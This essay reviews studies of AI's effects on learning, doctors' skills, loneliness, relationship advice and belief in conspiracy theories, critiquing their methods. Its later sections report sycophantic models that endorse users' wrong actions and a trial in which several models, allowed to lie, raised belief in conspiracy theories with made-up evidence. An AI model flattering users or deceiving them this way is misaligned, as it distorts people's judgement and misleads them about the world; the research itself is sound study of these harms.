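Many of the studies are also poorly designed. *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford review which found that only about 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education could establish cause. The essay also reports that a journal retracted a prominent meta-analysis showing very large gains, but only after it had received 400,000 views.

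More selective reviews still find some benefit. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education that is updated as new studies come out. Its first version, from January 2026, included 15 studies from a search of 932 records. The average effect was 0.31 (95% credible interval 0.06 to 0.58), so a benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain.

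There is also some evidence that the way researchers measure learning doesn't explain the large benefits. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used different kinds of assessment. But students can do a written test or a marked project with or without AI, so this comparison may miss the distinction that mattered most in Turkey, which was whether students had AI during the assessment.

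Even an unbiased average would not show whether ordinary use helps, because many experiments test tools that teachers or researchers designed for learning, and test them in supervised lessons. The Chinese students mostly used general assistants at home, where it was easier to have the AI do the work for them. AI could therefore help in most experiments and still do harm in most home use.

### Colonoscopy after AI became routine

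Experienced professionals can lose skills they already have, as well as students failing to acquire them. The best-known evidence that AI can cause this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the video and mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the doctors did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of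 about 1.5 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Unlike Casner's study of pilots, this one has an earlier measure of performance. But it has no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients can also differ in their symptoms or in why their doctors referred them.

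The doctors were also busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Doctors with more patients may spend less time examining each one and so miss more.

The results with AI make these explanations more plausible. With the system switched on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection rates in trials. Detection may therefore have been lower that winter for reasons unrelated to skill, with the AI making up some of the difference. The doctors may also have become so much less careful that the AI couldn't make up for it.

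Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, perhaps because they had grown used to waiting for the system to mark something. An adenoma missed through inattention is just as serious for the patient, but inattention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups unaided. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within a few weeks, inattention would be the likelier explanation.

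### Lawyers and support staff

There is some evidence that people in other professions can learn from using AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers' unaided work improved after they had used it, but junior lawyers' did not. A senior lawyer can probably tell why a suggested claim is better than the one they would have written, and remember it for next time, whereas a junior lawyer may only see that the draft looks professional.

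Experience does not always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Cruces and colleagues, in which adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI on a later task without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support agents whose assistant suggested replies during chats. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. By contrast, programmers who used AI to learn a new code library did worse on a quiz afterwards.

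Some of these differences may be due to what the tool shows its user. Support agents read each suggested reply before sending it, so they see dozens of examples a day of how to handle a customer. A box around a growth on a screen shows a doctor where that growth is, but doesn't show how to find the next one.

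## Experiments on loneliness, advice and relationships

To study relationships, researchers mostly have to ask people how lonely they feel, whom they have seen and whether they enjoyed the company, whereas they can test a student's algebra with an exam taken without the assistant. Many researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they have feelings such as no longer being close to anyone. Scores tend to be stable, so even a small change after a few weeks is worth explaining.

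The results also depend heavily on what the comparison group did. For example, using a chatbot could be worse for loneliness than talking to a new acquaintance but no worse than keeping a diary.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. The team randomly assigned people to type to the chatbot, talk to it in a neutral voice mode or talk to it in a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures.

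That last result doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since someone whose relationship ends during the trial may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether having one at all makes people lonelier.

The paper's abstract has changed since March 2025. The first version reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text chatbots, but that the advantage shrank with heavy use. The current version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, an article about a later trial, still quotes the first version. The newer conclusion is safer, because nine groups and four outcomes allow dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. Small effects are still possible, since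 about 327 people used each of the three modes and a simple comparison of two modes therefore has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend, who listened, sympathised and checked in. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam could also remember and return to something a student had mentioned days earlier.

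404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after journaling. But after two weeks, those who had chatted with Sam were about as lonely as those who had journaled, writing fourteen sentences in total.

Sam did worse than the human partners despite showing more empathy, as judged by a GPT model that rated about 2,000 daily conversations for the researchers. The students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to support someone else. That is plausible, but the trial didn't vary whether students could give support, and their human partners had other advantages. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*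 that the pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group.

When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the pairs continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the human partners exchanged contact details. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with the possible start of a friendship. Most of the students also weren't very lonely, and they were on a campus full of other people looking for friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says that an AI companion might still be valuable to people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

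*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of the experiments, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another human. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one told to be useless had none, so the benefit can't come just from typing for 15 minutes. The benefit also recurred when people had a conversation every day for a week.

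Both results can be right, because the experiments measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt after a conversation, whereas the British Columbia researchers used a general measure of loneliness before and after two weeks. If the relief lasts only for the evening, someone could feel better every evening and be just as lonely at the end of the month. Li compares this relief to a painkiller. It can be well worth having, for example at night when nobody else is awake, but it is a poor reason to put off seeking more lasting help.

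*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a more encouraging pilot programme in New York, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This drop is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people may join such a programme when they are loneliest, and many would feel better some weeks later anyway.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games without AI. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships.

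The researchers did find that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships, and that people who wanted company more were more likely to see it that way. They call this a possible cause for concern. However, their main measure of social impact didn't distinguish harm from benefit. Participants rated the effect on a scale with 4 as neutral, and the researchers scored each answer x as |x − 4|, so a 2 (harmful) counted the same as a 6 (helpful). The finding could mean that lonely people who think of Replika as a person are at risk, or that it helps them.

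By far the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, found harm. The researchers asked about half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, there were 12,365 participants, and those in the AI group found the conversations pleasant. But they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), listed loneliness, well-being and real-life contact as outcomes, so the researchers did not pick these results out afterwards.

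| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other styles of chatbot | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student | No fall, unlike the comparison group |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
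| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |

The French result is consistent with the smaller trials, which had only 90 to 100 people in each group and could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The French study had about 6,000 people in each group, which puts its margin of error below 0.04 standard deviations, so its effect could be statistically clear and still very small.

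The comparison with life as usual is a weakness, because the AI group had to talk about themselves every day for four weeks while the others had no task. The daily self-examination might have caused some of the harm. Louis Fréget suggests that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, but a long diary entry might do the same. Keeping a journal did not make the British Columbia students lonelier, but they wrote only one sentence a day, which leaves little room to brood. A French group who wrote at length about their feelings without AI would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of self-examination.

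### Taking assistants away

Most of these trials had people use AI for personal conversation, which makes up very little of its ordinary use. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues instead took assistants away from people who already used ChatGPT. About 84% of participants said they used it most for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

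Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial ran between May and July 2026 and had 306 people in the two-week group and 319 in the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group is a better comparison than people who carried on as usual, because people in both groups had agreed to abstain and had some reason to expect an effect.

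| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The effect on satisfaction with social contact fell just short of statistical significance, and emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. The abstract says that abstaining significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference in the daily surveys could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The clear result was that the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day.

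The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the effect on loneliness, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The later estimate of 0.16 has a wider interval, about 0.03 to 0.30, so the apparent growth between the two surveys could easily be noise. Zhao and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

#### Money, dropout and self-report

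People in the two-week group received an $80 bonus if they abstained, while those in the one-day group received $5.71. The extra $74 might have made people feel better about life, or paid for dinner with a friend. But if the money had simply cheered them up, their emotional state should also have improved, and it didn't.

The difference in pay probably also affected who stayed in the trial. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If another 12% of the one-day group would have stayed for a larger bonus, dropout could account for the whole effect only if loneliness fell by about 0.7 standard deviations more among those people than among the ones who stayed. That is a big difference, so dropout may have distorted the estimate but is unlikely to explain the whole effect. By the follow-up, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day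 group remained, and the same calculation requires a difference of more than one standard deviation.

Self-report is a more serious problem. At the follow-up, people from the two-week group reported using AI less than the other participants reported (by 0.43 standard deviations). About half of all participants also shared their ChatGPT usage records, which showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. The records vary too much between people to rule out a real reduction. But people who had spent two weeks resisting AI may also have come to think of themselves as lighter users than they were. If so, the trial could also have changed how they described their social lives.

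The participants were also people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A programmer who would lose a contract without it, or someone who relies on it for comfort every night, would probably have refused and might have reacted quite differently to giving it up.

#### What people did instead

In their written comments, 42% of the two-week group described improvements in their social lives, about the same share reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results. About 8% said they had turned to other people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. Slightly more (9%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions, which is a different kind of displacement, since giving up any absorbing website could have the same effect.

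There was no sign that people worked longer to make up for losing the assistant, or that they worked less to make time for socialising. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that assistants free up time for friends. If ChatGPT had been saving people several hours a week, losing it should have added to their working time or reduced their leisure. However, they may have put off the hardest tasks until the two weeks were over.

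Zhao and colleagues also expected that the effect might depend on how people had used AI before. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up (p = 0.02), but the hours people said they spent with AI each day made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

The trial didn't find that hours of use mattered, which is odd if AI causes loneliness by taking up time. But hours are a poor measure of lost contact, as they are of lost practice. A woman who spends three hours with ChatGPT on code she would otherwise have written alone hasn't lost any time with other people. People also estimate their own screen time badly, which would make any real link with hours look weaker. And the estimate for hours has a margin of error of about 0.09, almost as large as the main effect, so heavy users could have benefited noticeably more or less than light users without the trial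 detecting it.

Longer use may matter because people gradually lose the habit of asking each other for help. The researchers similarly suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines. But they didn't randomly assign people to open accounts in 2023, so early users may have differed from later ones in their jobs or personalities.

If time with the chatbot caused most of the link that Fang and colleagues found between heavy use and loneliness, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. They apparently didn't, which is weak evidence that the link exists at least partly because lonely people used chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month panel study, found some evidence of influence in both directions.

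### Assistants that take the user's side

An assistant can also affect relationships through the advice it gives about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average.

This appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions in 39% of cases, while the models did so in about 87% on average, 48 points more. Those rates count only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side in 885 of 3,027 answers, so it would have explicitly approved of the user's actions only about a quarter of the time.

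Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Choosing only such posts is a little unfair to the models, because any disagreement with the forum counted as too much approval. The researchers found similar results when they used judgements from paid volunteers instead of the forum's. In a third set of prompts, which described lying, forgery and other harmful acts, the models approved in 47% of the cases in which they took a side.

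Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people chatted live with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

| Effect of an approving AI, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
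|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

For the real conflicts, people's belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or change their behaviour fell by about half a point. These effects are large for a single conversation but smaller than those for imagined conflicts, probably because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels.

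Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. Making the reply warmer or more mechanical didn't change its influence either. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

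In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody could establish who had been at fault. Some participants may have done nothing wrong and so had no reason to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement because outsiders agreed that the character the participant imagined being was at fault. None of the experiments checked whether people later reconciled.

#### Three weeks of affirmation

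Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied what happens when such conversations become routine. Their main trial had 1,364 participants. Most had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. The conversations were about something unwise the user was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

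People with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI (*d* = 0.20). This difference is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. Both groups were fairly satisfied and spent about the same amount of time with other people.

This experiment comes close to testing the argument about rising expectations, and the result partly supports it. People with the affirming AI did not feel significantly less understood by others. But they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. A statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to lower satisfaction. The affirming AI seems to have raised the standard people compared their friends with, without changing how understood they felt by those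 friends. The analysis can't prove this, because the researchers assigned the AI's style but not how understood people felt.

A separate experiment with 592 people showed how this might begin. After one conversation with an affirming AI, people expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). Over three weeks, people who used the affirming AI became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. A measure of social time would miss the change if a man spent as much time with his sister as before but stopped telling her about his marriage.

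The trial leaves some doubt about how far ordinary assistants have this effect. The researchers chose topics for which flattery was likely to matter, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although they had registered it in advance. They measured satisfaction each week but surveyed the group without AI only at the start and the end, so the reported difference is between the affirming AI and the neutral one. The neutral AI might itself have made people more or less satisfied than no AI. But the affirming AI forgot each conversation after it ended, and an assistant that remembers a user's work, family and health could make the user feel better understood than this one did.

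Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that people had more in-person contact when they gave up AI. These results are compatible. If talking to any assistant replaces some human contact, people with an affirming AI and people with a neutral one would lose about the same amount, so comparing the two groups would show no difference.

Users may choose affirming assistants even when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated approving replies as higher in quality and were 13%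 more willing to return to the AI that gave them. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

#### Does affirmation turn people against each other?

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for their result, that people who complained about a friend to an affirming AI came away thinking worse of the friend. They found no support for it. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the affirming AI did not blame the other person more than people who talked to the neutral AI did, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

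That seems to conflict with Cheng's finding that one conversation made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. The outcomes differed slightly, since a person can feel justified without blaming anyone else more, but the choice of comparison probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so their result reflects both any confidence people gained from approval and any they lost from criticism.

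Suppose people start a conversation at 5 out of 7 in their belief that they were right. An approving AI moves them to 5.2, as does a neutral one, because it raises no objection. A disapproving AI moves them to 4.2. An experiment like Cheng's, which compares approving and disapproving AIs, would find a one-point effect, while one like Ibrahim's, which compares approving and neutral AIs, would find none. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took their attempts at neutral replies as implicit approval, which makes a pattern like this more likely. Ibrahim's null result would then be less reassuring than it looks, since the neutral AI could have left people just as sure of themselves as the approving one did.

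A single experiment could settle much of this by recording people's opinions and then randomly assigning them to a conversation with an approving, neutral or disapproving AI, or to no conversation. Ideally, a different team would run it, because Cheng and Lee worked on both sycophancy papers, and Ibrahim and a co-author also worked on Zhao's trial.

As with medical advice, the harm in practice depends on who else the user would have asked. A man whose brother would have told him to apologise is worse off for asking an affirming assistant instead. If his friends always take his side, he may have lost very little, though he would have been better off with an assistant that would disagree with him.

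## Experiments on beliefs about the world

Researchers can check whether a news photograph is fake or an election was stolen, whereas nobody could establish who was at fault in the real quarrels that people described to Cheng's chatbots. An assistant could correct a particular false belief, leave people better or worse at telling true claims from false ones without help (a skill psychologists call *discernment*), or shift their opinion on a question such as the death penalty, where facts matter but don't settle the answer. We can infer little about one of these effects from evidence about another, since a person can give up one false belief and later adopt a new one.

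### Correcting a false belief

Psychologists long doubted that evidence could do much to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because believers seemed to hold them for other reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The model restated the theory in a sentence, the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, and the model then argued against it for three rounds. A control group chatted about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

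In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, writes that a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public data and that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as described. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still found a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. These experiments are useful because most of the other replications come from the original team.

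*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more studies, with 2,193 people. Participants' average belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in one study and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the other, where the control group's fell by only 1.4 points. Most people became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 17% crossed to the "false" side in one study and 23% in the other.

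The researchers also varied the conversation to find out why it worked. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them, calling the exchange a debate or halving the length of the replies made no clear difference, although the study could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points. When the model was instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This counts against the idea that participants lowered their ratings out of politeness, since these participants were also told that their theory was false. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. A good article might therefore have much of the same effect, if believers could find one that answered their own reasons.

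Prompting people to reflect, like presenting facts, may weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, published in *Misinformation Review*, reports that a chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory weakened their conviction. Who people think they are talking to seems to matter less. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

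Old conspiracy theories are easier for a model to argue against, because its training data includes decades of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested theories that were only days old, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed the theory with a model than among people who chatted about something else, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts. The second comparison is valuable because people could realistically read such a list instead of consulting an assistant.

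Similar conversations have also weakened more political beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that addressed the specific claim each person believed reduced their confidence in it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting fall in such beliefs and warmer views of Jews.

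In all these experiments, the researchers asked people about their doubtful beliefs and set up the AI to make them reconsider. Outside a laboratory, a believer has to raise the subject and take the answer seriously. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults check climate claims with ChatGPT. Their credibility ratings depended mainly on their own characteristics, and were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus and people who already knew ChatGPT. The people with the most to learn may therefore give the answers the least weight. But pooling three of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues estimate that belief fell by nearly 11 points even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average.

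### Telling true from false without help

If a debunking conversation taught people something general, they should be harder to convince of the next conspiracy theory. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though they did seem to lower belief in conspiracies in general by about 3 points (p = 0.04). Even a clear result might not mean better judgement, because someone who doubts every conspiracy theory will score well on a list of false ones but also dismiss the real ones.

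Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, avoided this problem by using both real and fake news. Their 67 participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real. Two were real, and AI had generated the other two. They then discussed these items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued with them if they were wrong. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, and then judged four new ones by themselves.

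Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. They switched to the right answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong one, and kept the right answer in 99% of the others. If *a* is their accuracy before the conversation, then

0.811(1 − a) − 0.013a = 0.213

so they got about 73% right alone and 94% with the chatbot.

The chatbot had an advantage that real assistants lack, because the researchers had removed the 6 items out of 55 that it misclassified. If they had kept those items, and the chatbot had talked people into errors as easily as out of them, accuracy with it would have been about 85%, still clearly better than 73%.

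#### Which measure fell

The study is best known for a 15-point fall in people's accuracy without the chatbot. The researchers measured this accuracy twice in each session:

| When people judged items alone | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| Straight after using the chatbot | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |

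The 15-point fall is in accuracy straight after using the chatbot, compared with the same test at the end of the first session. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* and Trattner both describe this correctly. But MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started", which implies that people had become worse at spotting fakes in general. Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of that general ability, and its fall could be due to chance.

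Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the steeper fall reflects short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness. That may be right, but the data are too imprecise to tell, because the two falls differ by 8.5 points with a margin of error of about 12. A loss of about 11 points on both measures would fit the results roughly as well as a loss that appears only after using the chatbot.

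The study also had no control group that judged news for a month without AI, so the fall may be due to boredom or harder items in the third session. Each test had only four items, so a fall of 15 percentage points means the average person got about 0.6 fewer right. The paper also reports 1,512 ratings for each part of the study, nearly twice the 804 that 67 people would produce by judging four items in each of three sessions. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. These losses can't by themselves explain the fall, because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, but those 67 may be unusual.

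Almost all of the fall came from fake items. If people had just become more willing to call items real, they should have got more of the real items right, but they didn't. That makes a loss of discernment more plausible, whatever caused it.

Eighteen of the 67 participants began by doubting the chatbot and ended up more confident in it. Some said it had taught them to identify true information. The 15-point drop is an average for the whole group, so the accuracy of these eighteen may not have fallen, but they had little evidence that it had risen.

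#### Whether questions work better than answers

People judged fake items more accurately after using the chatbot if it had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). The Media Lab concludes that assistants that ask questions may be better for learning than those that give answers. But the chatbot argued with people who were wrong and agreed with those who were right, so its conversations differed depending on how well people judged the items. Guiding questions correlated more strongly with people's accuracy at the start of sessions (0.46), as would be expected if the chatbot asked better judges more questions. The researchers also tested many conversational strategies, so a few would look significant by chance.

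A larger study that Trattner summarises randomly assigned when people saw an AI's verdict. Its 552 participants practised checking health claims. One group saw the verdict straight away. Another saw the evidence and had to judge the claim before seeing the verdict. A third group practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 people returned to judge 16 new claims with written evidence but no AI. Those who had judged first did no better than those who had seen the verdict straight away, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the people who saw the verdict straight away got 70% right, an odds ratio of 0.79 would put those who judged first at 65%. Every group practised, so the study can't show whether either form of AI help improved or damaged people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

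### Knowing facts and understanding a subject

A person can have accurate beliefs about a subject and still understand it poorly. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from an AI summary with learning from ordinary web links. Participants read about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts, those who had read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, and people who read that advice were less inclined to follow it.

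Melumad and Yun argue that links give people deeper knowledge by making them find and combine information themselves. However, the advice people wrote reflects effort as well as knowledge, and someone who has just read a tidy summary may see little point in writing a long answer. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge more directly and found that students with access to AI did slightly better, even a week later. Summaries may work well for picking up the main facts but less well for learning how those facts fit together. Similarly, in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people whose search an AI had steered mentioned more concepts in their written summaries, while the comparison group drew more connections between concepts.

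### Assistants that argue for falsehoods

The factual claims that make a chatbot good at debunking can persuade people even when they are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued against the theory or one that argued for it. The researchers allowed the model to lie except where they told it to be truthful.

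| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, these models could mislead people about as well as they could inform them. In the experiments with the first two versions of GPT-4o, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, based on evidence that GPT-4o had made up.

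Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, with little effect on its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. In the rest, it could still raise belief by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context, much like the selective chatbot in Chandra's simulations. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even when allowed to lie, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear it argue for one.

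After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims and undid the damage. People ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately and the researchers told people they had been misled, whereas someone misled outside an experiment might never be corrected or told.

People who said they trusted AI had beliefs that were easier to change in both directions, whereas frequent users' beliefs were harder to change. Frequent users may have learned to doubt what assistants tell them, or they may have differed from the start. Either way, researchers who measure only hours of use could mistake heavy use for uncritical trust.

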